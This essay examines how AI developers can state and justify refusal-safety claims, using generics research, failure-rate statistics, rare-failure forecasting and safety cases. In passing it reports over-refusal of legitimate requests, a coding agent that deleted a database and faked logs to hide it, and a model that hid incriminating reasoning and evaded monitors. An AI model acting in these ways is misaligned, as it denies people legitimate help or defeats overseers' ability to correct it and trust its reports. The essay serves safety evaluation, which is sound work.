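Strevens uses the work of the astronomer Henrietta Leavitt to explain how someone can refer to an unknown mechanism. She found that certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud vary in brightness, and that the brighter ones take longer to complete a cycle. She didn't know what made them vary, but her hypothesis was about whatever mechanism did, in those stars and any others like them. Similarly, M's developer could point to the 9,492 refusals in short chats and refer to whatever mechanism produced them.

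This works only if a single mechanism produced nearly all of M's refusals. "Diabetes causes high blood sugar" turned out to cover two mechanisms: in one the body makes no insulin, and in the other its cells can't use insulin properly. Strevens thinks such a claim can still be useful. But Victorian doctors' claims about "hysteria" had no target mechanism, and he regards these as defective rather than false. M's refusals could be more like diabetes, with more than one mechanism behind them. UK AISI's testers needed much longer to break models' safeguards against biological misuse than those against other harmful content. This may mean that different mechanisms are at work, or that developers trained one mechanism harder in some subjects.

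Strevens also assumes that mechanisms are deterministic, so that T always produces its effect when O holds. But M's eight failures in short chats seem to have happened by chance, with nothing interfering. The developer would therefore have to weaken "bring about" to "make very likely", and customers would then want to know the probability.

His account does allow the claim to be false however often M refuses, because its truth depends on what triggers the refusals. Suppose T responds to alarming words and not to danger itself. Then danger doesn't cause refusal through T, and "M refuses dangerous requests" would be false even though M refused 99.8% of them in the first trial.

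### Danger or the signs of danger

Some evidence comes from requests that models shouldn't refuse. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish between rules that deserve obedience and rules that don't. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In most cases, either the rule was indefensible, for example because it was imposed retroactively or by an illegitimate authority, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. In a control group, the rule was fair. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and another model judged the responses. In the table, a response counts as a refusal if the user still couldn't do what they had asked about, even if the model offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer.

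| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| To get round a fair rule | 95.8% |
| To get round a rule that didn't deserve obedience | 75.4% |
| The same, where helping required no dangerous knowledge | 59.6% |

The last two figures imply that models refused about 87% of the time when helping someone break such a rule required dangerous knowledge, such as how to bypass a security system. The danger therefore seems to have raised the refusal rate by roughly 27 percentage points. But the models still refused most of the requests without such danger, apparently because somebody wanted to break a rule.

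Pattison and colleagues found that the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience in 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, and that more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Both figures are probably too high, because human reviewers found that the judging model counted responses as including this discussion too readily. Still, a model can evidently recognise a good reason to help and refuse anyway.

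The experiment doesn't cleanly separate danger from its surface signs, because breaking even a bad rule can hurt somebody, and the software that checked for dangerous knowledge may have flagged too many cases. The models also differed widely. Those in the GPT-5.4 family helped with at most 10.8% of the requests to get round bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to get round fair rules, so it was more permissive without being much better at telling bad rules from fair ones.

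Pattison and colleagues also cite a study by Justin Cui and others, who compared how safe 32 models were with how often they refused harmless requests that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests generally refused more harmless ones too. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.89 out of a possible 1.

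To see how this could happen, suppose a language model scores every request by how dangerous it looks and refuses if the score is above a cut-off. Harmless requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones 3. The scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut-off | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 2% |
| 1 | 98% | 16% |

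Lowering the cut-off for refusal makes the model look much safer, though it has become no better at recognising danger. Differences in cut-offs between developers could alone produce a strong correlation between refusing dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. The correlation would be weaker if models differed mainly in how well they recognised danger, because the better ones would refuse more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones.

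Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, have looked for the mechanism more directly. According to Pattison and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhao and others found that models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. If so, a model can answer a harmful request either because it doesn't represent the request as harmful or because it does but still doesn't refuse. Other researchers have induced refusals by altering a model's internal activity as it runs, so some of these internal states cause refusal and are not just signs of it. In 2026 Sofroniew and others changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail by altering its internal representations of emotions. Unsafe behaviour may therefore also depend on states that have little to do with how dangerous a request is.

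### The same refusals from different causes

Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a model's outputs in a limited set of tests can't show which disposition produced them. A refusal may come from a stable grasp of why the request is harmful, from a habit that depends on signs of being tested, or from a strategy of deceiving the tester.

Zare proposes telling these apart by temporarily disturbing a model's internal activity and watching whether its earlier behaviour returns afterwards. Almost any system drifts back once a disturbance ends, so the experimenter needs a second model that behaves identically in ordinary tests but for a different reason. For M, this could be a copy from before its safety training, instructed to refuse dangerous requests. If M recovers without a reminder and the copy doesn't, M's refusals have a more durable source. Zare reports no results,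 and points out that a bad disposition could be just as durable as a good one.

M's developer could start with something much cheaper. Suppose it writes dangerous and harmless requests in both alarming and mild words, and M refuses these shares of them:

| | Alarming words | Mild words |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99.9% | 71% |
| Harmless | 38% | 1% |

M responds to both danger and wording. When requests are mildly worded, M refuses dangerous ones 70 percentage points more often than harmless ones. But alarming words alone make M refuse more than a third of harmless requests. These figures fit M's 99.8% in the first trial only if nearly all the dangerous requests there used alarming words.

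A hospital whose patients tend to use mild language should expect a rate closer to 71%. It can use that figure without knowing whether M has a disposition or which mechanism produces its refusals. But the developer had a reason to run the test only because it suspected that M's refusals depended partly on wording. If it retrains M to be less sensitive to wording, it will have to measure all four rates again.

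## Would a failure rate with stated conditions say more?

A hospital that knows M refuses 71% of mildly worded dangerous requests can plan for the other 29%, but if it has read only "M refuses dangerous requests", it has to guess how often M fails. Linguists call a claim like this a generic. Generics, such as "birds fly", are general claims without a word like "all" or "most" to indicate how many cases they cover. Psychologists have studied what people infer from generics and how much evidence they want before accepting one.

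### How people hear the bare sentence

Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman published the best-known experiment in 2010, and *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. The experiment used invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One group read sentences such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Another group learned the percentage first (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the same sentence was true. The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. In the second group, the percentages at which people accepted the sentence averaged about 70%. When the sentence began with "most", the two averages were about the same.

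Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 adults, added a 100% level, and again found a large gap. They then found a gap for sentences about invented groups of people too.

The 70% comes from averaging the levels at which people accepted the sentence, so it isn't the lowest percentage they would accept. Someone who accepts the sentence at 50, 70 and 90% scores 70. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal object to this scoring in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, because a person who accepted "at least one lorch has purple feathers" at all five levels would score 50%, though a single lorch would be enough. When they instead asked participants directly for the minimum percentage, gaps of around ten percentage points appeared for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" as well. For generics, the gap was statistically significant when the feature was dangerous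 but not when it was ordinary. So the size of the gap for generics is uncertain, and a developer who changes "refuses" to "usually refuses" won't get rid of the problem.

Stricter words such as "all" may not help much either. In the *Do Ducks Lay Eggs* experiment, people overwhelmingly judged "ducks lay eggs" true. Many also accepted "all ducks lay eggs", although most ducks don't, since males and ducklings can't.

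M refused 99.8% of dangerous requests in the first trial, so a reader who inferred 95% from the developer's sentence would underestimate it. But many people would probably accept the same sentence about a model that refused 70%. Per million dangerous requests, that model would fail 300,000 times and M would fail 2,000 times. The sentence would also stay the same if M improved from 99.8% to 99.98%, even though that would prevent nine in ten of its failures.

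The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued that people readily accept generics about dangerous features, because failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although only about 1% of them do. If Leslie is right, "M refuses attackers" and "M helps attackers" could both sound true, the first because M nearly always refuses and the second because helping an attacker is alarming even when it is rare.

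Recent experiments give her only weak support. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) showed 175 psychology students how many members of two groups of fictional aliens had some feature. The students then rated a generic about one group from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3 (very justifiable).

| Share of the group with the feature | Rating, dangerous feature | Rating, harmless feature |
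|---|---|---|
| About 25% | −1.30 | −1.33 |
| About 50% | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| About 75% | 1.39 | 1.41 |

Danger made a significant difference only in the middle row, and the difference was small. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found that danger made people readier to assert a generic, but only about as much as making the feature three or four percentage points more common. That was too little to make people accept generics about rare features. The researchers also cite a similarly small effect that Lin Bian and Cimpian found in both generics and sentences about an individual's habits, which is relevant here because M is one model and not a kind of animal.

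The participants in these studies saw the numbers. Someone who knew that M had answered 20 requests out of 10,000 would probably reject "M helps attackers", but a newspaper reader who hears about one successful attack has no such count. The reader may also mean something other than a claim about frequency. Cella and colleagues cite research suggesting that people take "Ticks carry Lyme disease" to be about what ticks are disposed to do, not how many of them do it. "M helps attackers" would then mean that attackers can get M to help, which is true.

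AI researchers write generics about their own systems. Allaway (2025), in *Researching Responsible and Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, gives the example "Our model outperforms or performs comparably to the baselines." A past-tense report might serve researchers better. *Generics in science communication* found that people judged generic scientific conclusions to apply more widely than past-tense ones, but judged the past-tense ones more credible. "M refused 9,980 of 10,000 dangerous requests" may therefore be easier to believe than "M refuses dangerous requests", and less likely to mislead.

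The conditions can still disappear when somebody passes the claim on. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether chatbots keep the limits on a study's findings. According to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, the 4,900 chatbot summaries in the study were five times more likely than human experts' summaries to overgeneralise, and asking for accuracy made this worse. Those chatbots date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. But a customer who asks a chatbot to summarise M's system card could well get the claim back without its conditions.

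### Which cases go into the rate

A failure rate leaves less to guess than a generic, but it still depends on which cases someone chose to test. M's rate was 0.2% in the first trial, where 5% of conversations were long. If 40% had been long, the same model would have had a rate of about 1.01%, or about 10,100 failures per million dangerous requests instead of 2,000.

In general, if a share wₖ of a customer's dangerous requests belongs to category k, and M fails on a share rₖ of that category, the customer's failure rate is

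r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The developer can measure the failure rate under each condition, but only the customer can know how often each condition will occur in their own use. If the developer publishes only the overall failure rate, that figure depends on how often each condition occurred in the developer's test, and the customer can't recalculate it for their own use.

Totals can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a rival developer tests its model, N, on a harder mixture of requests.

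| Model | Failure rate in short chats | Failure rate in long conversations | Long conversations in the developer's test | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.084% | 2.4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| N | 0.05% | 2% | 20% | 0.44% |

N is safer than M in both short chats and long conversations, yet its overall failure rate is more than twice as high. A customer who compared only the last column would buy the worse model, and N's developer would lose the sale because it had tested more thoroughly.

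Separate rates for each category solve this problem only if the developer has recorded the categories that matter. M fails on 0.1% of dangerous requests in alarming words and 29% of those in mild words. At those rates, an overall failure rate of 0.2% would mean that only about 35 of the 10,000 requests in the first trial used mild words. If 10% of a hospital's dangerous requests use mild words, M will fail on about 3% of them all, 15 times the published rate. The developer had recorded conversation length but not wording, so the hospital could have corrected for length but would not have known to correct for wording.

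A failure rate also depends on what the number of failures is divided by. If one message in 10,000 is a dangerous request, a developer whose model fails on 0.2% of dangerous requests can also say that the model gives dangerous help in one message in five million. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds far more reassuring, mostly because people rarely ask for anything dangerous.

### The changes a claim survives

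The hospital mostly asks what would happen if something were different, for instance if a patient wrote in Hindi or pasted in a long letter. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, the philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) base their account of explanation on questions of this kind. They require a generalisation to be invariant, which means that it continues to hold when certain things change. They reject the older view that every successful explanation must appeal to a law.

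Woodward had already argued in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) that invariance comes in degrees, and that a generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time and place. His sentence about drivers in England, for example, would still hold if the weather changed or somebody bought a new car, but not if Parliament changed the rule.

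Suppose a gardener believes that each extra litre of water a week makes a certain plant two centimetres taller. She can test this by giving the plant more water, as long as she does nothing else that affects its height, such as moving it into the sun. Woodward calls such a change an intervention, because any effect on the height comes entirely through the water. On his and Hitchcock's account, her rule explains something only if it holds under at least some interventions on the water. She can also change the soil or the temperature and check whether the rule still holds. It will eventually fail, since too much water will drown the plant, but by then she will know roughly under what conditions she can rely on it.

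For M, the factor to test is danger instead of water. An evaluator can compare matched dangerous and harmless requests, then repeat the comparison in other conditions. In the developer's experiment with alarming and mild words, danger raised M's refusal rate by 61.9 percentage points when the words were alarming and by 70 when they were mild. The claim "danger raises M's refusal rate by at least 60 percentage points" was true with both wordings. The claim "M refuses at least 99% of dangerous requests" was true only with alarming words, because the rate fell from 99.9% to 71% when the words were mild. Someone studying how M works would be more interested in the first claim, but the hospital needs the second.

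So a developer has to draw up a range for a particular claim and not for the model as a whole. Take the claim that M fails on at most 0.5% of dangerous requests. The invented results so far give it this range, starting from a short chat in alarming words:

| Change | M's failure rate | Does the claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Yes |
| New requests of the same kinds, without long documents | About 0.1% | Yes |
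| Role-play | 1% | No |
| Long conversation | 2.4% | No |
| Mild words | 29% | No |
| Very long pasted document | Unmeasured, but 31 repeatable failures | Probably not |
| Role-play in a long conversation | Unmeasured | Probably not |
| Cipher | Unmeasured | Unknown |
| Another system prompt, or fine-tuned weights | Unmeasured | Unknown |

This range is very small, but the developer could have reported all of it without extra work, and readers could not have inferred it from the first trial's 0.2%.

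A list of changes that a claim survives also differs from a list of exceptions in how it treats untested cases. "M refuses dangerous requests, except in long conversations" covers requests in cipher, because nobody excluded them. If the claim instead listed the changes it survives, it would not cover those requests until somebody tested them. The developer would then have a reason to run the test, since a good result would let it claim more, whereas a list of exceptions gives it a reason not to test ciphers.

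The list of possible interfering factors never ends, and stating a range doesn't solve that problem. It lets a developer avoid making claims about factors nobody has examined, which is honest but doesn't protect customers from them. Customers are protected only if somebody also keeps the model inside its range, as the makers of driverless cars try to do with their cars.

### Where a driverless car may drive

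Engineers define an operating domain for a driverless car, which is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The domain may specify a city, types of road, a top speed and kinds of weather. A car that can't drive in snow can still be a good product in Phoenix if it stays off the road on the rare day when it snows.

A company that runs driverless cars can also state a failure rate, for instance by comparing its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers. The result depends heavily on which human drivers it chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and that the company's cars have 0.8 on city streets. The cars' crash rate is then 80% lower than that of people on the same streets, but only 68% lower than that of people who drive half their miles on freeways, who average 2.5.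 Choosing which human miles to count raises the same difficulty as choosing M's dangerous requests.

An operating domain can also shrink. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the permit of the driverless taxi company Waymo. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, near Burlingame. An incident on Highway 280 had also involved highway patrol vehicles. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo trying to pass a patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

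The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its operating areas, which Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued. (Technopolis News explains that Waymo extended the pause voluntarily, although its own headline has California ordering a nationwide halt. Journalists can lose a claim's limits without any help from a chatbot.)

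A low rate of injury crashes would be compatible with the DMV's finding. A car could drive into a closure every day without changing that rate until it hit a worker. Even a few injuries would barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Passengers can use such a rate to judge the risk of ordinary journeys quite well, but the DMV was asking about the risk to road workers.

Waymo and the DMV could withdraw one part of the company's operations and leave the rest because they could describe those operations by type of road. If Waymo had claimed only that its cars drive safely, other things being equal, it would have been hard to say whether the closures refuted the claim, and harder to say what should happen next. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV has reason to be demanding, because the cars drove into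 construction zones again after similar incidents had led to a restriction and corrective steps in May.

The cars had trouble with construction closures and police traffic control, but the restriction covers freeways. It rules out many ordinary freeway journeys and leaves open city streets, which also have construction zones. However, an instruction to avoid closures would rely on the ability that was in doubt, because a car that enters a closed lane has failed either to recognise the closure or to respond to it properly. Maps show which roads are freeways, so an operator can keep the car off them before the journey starts.

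The same test applies to M. A hospital could end each chat after 50 messages and pass the patient to a member of staff, because software can count messages reliably. It could also reject pasted documents over a certain length. But it can't filter out mildly worded dangerous requests, because a program that could spot them would already have solved M's problem. Of the three "no" rows in the table above, long conversations are easy to keep out, role-play is harder, and mild wording is practically impossible.

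Few people try to lure a Waymo taxi onto a freeway, but an attacker who reads M's published range will look for requests just outside it. Classifiers and message limits help only where they can detect what the attacker is doing. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can publish an operating domain but can't enforce it.

### What a narrow claim leaves out

A developer can always make a claim exact by narrowing it. M's developer could say that M, with certain weights and settings, refused 9,492 particular requests in the first trial. This claim can never have exceptions, but making it took no skill, because the developer just left out the requests that M answered. It also gives the hospital no basis for predicting what M will do tomorrow.

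Less extreme narrowing can also leave most failures out of the claim. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year, and 300 of them fall within a carefully stated range in which M fails 0.1% of the time. The hospital should expect 0.3 failures a year among those 300. If M fails on 2% of the other 700, the hospital should expect another 14 failures a year that the claim doesn't cover. The developer could lower the 0.1% to 0.05% by narrowing the range further, but this would improve the figure for requests that were already safe and leave more requests outside the range.

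Each added condition also leaves fewer test cases to support the claim. Seven languages, two conversation lengths, two kinds of wording, ten subjects, and the presence or absence of role-play make 560 combinations. If 10,000 requests are spread evenly, each combination gets about 18, too few to reveal a 1% failure rate in most of them. The developer therefore has to pool combinations that it believes are alike, and that belief is a general claim about M that goes beyond the counts.

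Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, argue that philosophers have confused two virtues when they praise generalisations for being stable. A generalisation has breadth, roughly, if it holds in a wide range of circumstances, and it gives guidance if it specifies those circumstances. The paper is about explanation, but the distinction also applies to safety claims. Adding "in short chats" to a claim about M gives more guidance, because a customer learns where to rely on the claim. It doesn't make M refuse in more situations, which would require the developer to improve M.

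A claim that covers more conditions is still useful, and a developer can often make one by stating a lower rate. In the experiment on wording, M refused at least 71% of dangerous requests whether the words were alarming or mild. The claim "M refuses at least 70% of dangerous requests in short chats, in alarming or mild words" is much weaker than a claim of 99.9%, but it covers patients whose wording the hospital can't control. The hospital can use it to decide how many staff it needs to read M's conversations.

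## Can a claim that allows exceptions justify deployment?

Before the hospital works out how many staff it needs to read M's conversations, it has to decide whether to let M talk to patients at all. M's developer has to decide whether to offer M to anyone. Either of them could start from the hedged claim and argue as follows:

1. Other things being equal, M refuses dangerous requests.
2. Other things will be equal in the proposed use.
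3. The failures that still occur will be tolerable.
4. So the developer may deploy M for that use.

The hedged claim does not support deployment by itself, because it implies nothing about how often something will interfere or how much harm a failure will do. The argument also needs the other two premises, about conditions and tolerability.

The premise about conditions can easily matter more than M's reliability in normal conditions. Suppose M fails on one dangerous request in 10,000 when nothing interferes and on 65% when something does. If something interferes with a share i of dangerous requests, M's failure rate is

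0.65i + 0.0001(1 − i)

With i at 1%, M fails about 6,600 times per million dangerous requests, and interference accounts for all but about 100 of those failures. Halving the share of requests that meet interference would therefore prevent about 3,250 failures, while making M ten times as reliable in undisturbed conditions would prevent about 90. But even if the developer could remove all interference, it would still have to show that the remaining failures are tolerable, and tests can provide only limited evidence of that.

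### What a clean test can show

Suppose the developer retrains M, and the new version refuses all 10,000 dangerous requests in a fresh test. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 such tests the bound is 0.03%, so the results are consistent with up to about 300 failures per million dangerous requests. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that.

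OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. Even a fairly small test would make that improvement clear. But the percentage doesn't show how many runs there were, and that number determines how high the true rate could still be. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 1,000 clean runs with a rate of up to 0.3%. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that a model only faking good behaviour could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. More runs wouldn't answer that objection, because these limits apply to deployment only if the model behaves in use as it does in the test.

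Whether 300 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. If each helps somebody dodge a $50 parking charge, the total loss is $15,000, which the developer could pay. But suppose the requests are for help with a weapon, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then 26%. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000 over a million requests, the developer would need a failure rate of at most one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million tests without a failure.

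### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers had already run into this problem by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than 340 years.

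Language models are much quicker to test than flight software. A developer can run thousands of copies, each of which replies in seconds, so testing 30 million requests is feasible. Finding 30 million realistic and independent requests is harder, because requests that software writes from a few thousand originals tend to omit the same kinds of cases the originals do. Even a grader that wrongly flagged only one response in 10,000 would leave people 3,000 false alarms to check, and a grader that missed a certain kind of harmful answer would miss it however many tests the developer ran.

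Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what an assessor should believe after a period without failures. If the assessor starts with no real idea of the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure the chance of another t hours without one is only about even. For M, an assessor who at first thinks every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would calculate

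P(next m requests all safe | n safe so far) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 will also have none is 50%, and the chance that the next million will have none is about 1%. An assessor can be more confident than this only by starting out more confident, for reasons other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual reasons, such as a careful development process, could support claims about extremely rare failures.

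### Forecasting from near misses

Recording a refusal only as a pass leaves out how likely M was to answer. Suppose M refuses two requests, but had a one in 100 chance of answering the first and a one in a billion chance of answering the second. Both count as passes, but the first was much closer to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

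They call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests and find p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to requests too rare for the sample to contain.

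The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In the invented example for M below, the developer measured the values in the first two rows and extended the line to get the others.

| Riskiest request in | Chance that M answers it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
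| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

M would probably have passed a test that tried 1,000 such requests once each. But the trend in its near misses suggests that a million requests would include one that M answers about 7% of the time, and anyone who found that request could keep sending it until M answered.

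Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. Their predictions of whether any request would produce the word in more than half of its responses were correct 75% of the time.

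They also tested ordinary use with no attacker. They gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, though a model may act differently in real work than when choosing between two options.

Measuring p by repetition is expensive when p is small. Angell and colleagues make it cheaper with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the change by giving each harmful response x the weight

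(probability of x from the real model)/(probability of x from the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and M gives it one time in 10,000. Each such answer sampled from the unsafe version counts as 0.0002 of a failure, which is the ratio of M's probability to the unsafe version's. Half the samples contain the answer, so the estimate is 0.0001, which matches M's actual rate. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights or something close to it, so most outsiders can't use it on a commercial model.

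Both methods get more out of a test than the rule of three does, but they need another assumption. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in use come from the same source as requests in the test, only in greater numbers, and they note that attackers may adapt. That assumption is the premise about conditions again, so the developer can't avoid it by doing better statistics. Jones and colleagues' largest forecasts also went only about a thousand times beyond the sample. An error of a factor of ten either way is good enough for planning how many complaints to expect, but it's much less comforting when the harm is a weapon, because a forecast of one failure would be compatible with ten.

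### Making other things equal

A developer can arrange the conditions in which a model is used instead of hoping they will be right. Nancy Cartwright thinks most regularities arise from such arrangements. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she calls the arrangement a nomological machine, which consists of parts with stable capacities, arranged in a stable way and shielded from outside influences. When the machine runs repeatedly, it produces the kind of regular behaviour that a law describes. Planets, for example, follow regular orbits because the sun is massive and nothing else large comes close. Similarly, the claim that milk in a refrigerator stays at four degrees holds as long as the insulation is intact, the power is on and people shut the door.

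On this view, "M refuses dangerous requests" could be true of M inside a particular arrangement and false of M elsewhere. Besides the classifiers, the arrangement for GPT-6 Astra includes tools that OpenAI uses to monitor every use of the model for signs of misaligned behaviour. Inside the company, OpenAI also encrypts the saved versions of the model, isolates it more strictly, and has software that pages staff who can stop a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups such measures by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

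Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that the software around an agent matters more than the model. They want this software to block dangerous actions and to accept a task as finished only when there is checkable evidence, such as a test run or a record of changed files. They surveyed 52 incidents and judged which layer outside the model could have prevented or reduced each one. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide it. A rule that a person must approve database deletions would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent was disposed to do.

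The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because after an accident somebody can nearly always name a barrier that would have prevented it, and a list of incidents leaves out the occasions when a model's training prevented harm. But Ng and colleagues draw a useful distinction between barriers that work whatever the model does, such as a sandbox with no network connection, and classifiers, which have to interpret text. The hospital can rely on a rule that M has no access to patients' records in a way that it can't rely on a filter for mildly worded dangerous requests.

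Developers often justify relying on several imperfect layers by saying that an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose M answers 0.2% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 1% of dangerous answers.

| How the filter does on the answers that M gives | Harmful answers per million dangerous requests |
|---|---|
| Misses 1%, as it does on dangerous answers in general | 20 |
| Misses 60%, because mild wording fools both | 1,200 |

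The first row assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent of M's. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for aircraft, where engineers had hoped to combine separately written programs that would rarely fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 programs that students wrote to one specification. In a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence for extremely rare failures would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid. Independence is especially doubtful when a developer builds the filter from a copy of M.

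A model, unlike a planet or the milk in a refrigerator, might also try to get past its shield. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being caught. Astra was following instructions in those tests, and in OpenAI's other evaluations it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, monitoring is part of the shield, and a more capable model may weaken it.

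### Exceptions in a safety case

A developer needs a way to combine test results, filters and assumptions so that others can find the gaps. Nuclear, railway and aviation engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. One common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence might be the 10,000 clean tests, and the argument would explain why they support a claim about M's use in the hospital.

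*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in AI safety cases into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based ones. For M, examples might be "M refuses dangerous requests", "M refuses dangerous requests in chats of up to 50 messages" and "M can't give working instructions for a pathogen". If the capability claim is true, exceptions to M's refusals don't matter for pathogens, because M lacks the knowledge to do harm by answering. Developers become unable to use this argument as models improve. For example, OpenAI can't use it for GPT-6 Astra's hacking, because the company judges that the model has reached the Critical level of capability in that area.

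Exceptions enter a safety case as defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim or its support. In 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method called eliminative argumentation around defeaters. Someone who expects a light to come on when she flicks a switch could doubt it because the bulb may be dead, the power may be off or the switch may not be connected. Each doubt she eliminates gives her more reason for confidence. In their method, a defeater casts doubt on a claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim, as in these examples for M.

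| Doubt | What it attacks | A way to eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| M answers mildly worded dangerous requests | The claim (rebutting) | Retrain M and test the new version |
| The grader overlooked harmful answers | The evidence (undermining) | Have experts mark a random sample again |
| Patients write differently from the testers | The step from the evidence to the claim (undercutting) | Test M on messages from real patients |
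| Something nobody has thought of will interfere | The step from the evidence to the claim (undercutting) | None |

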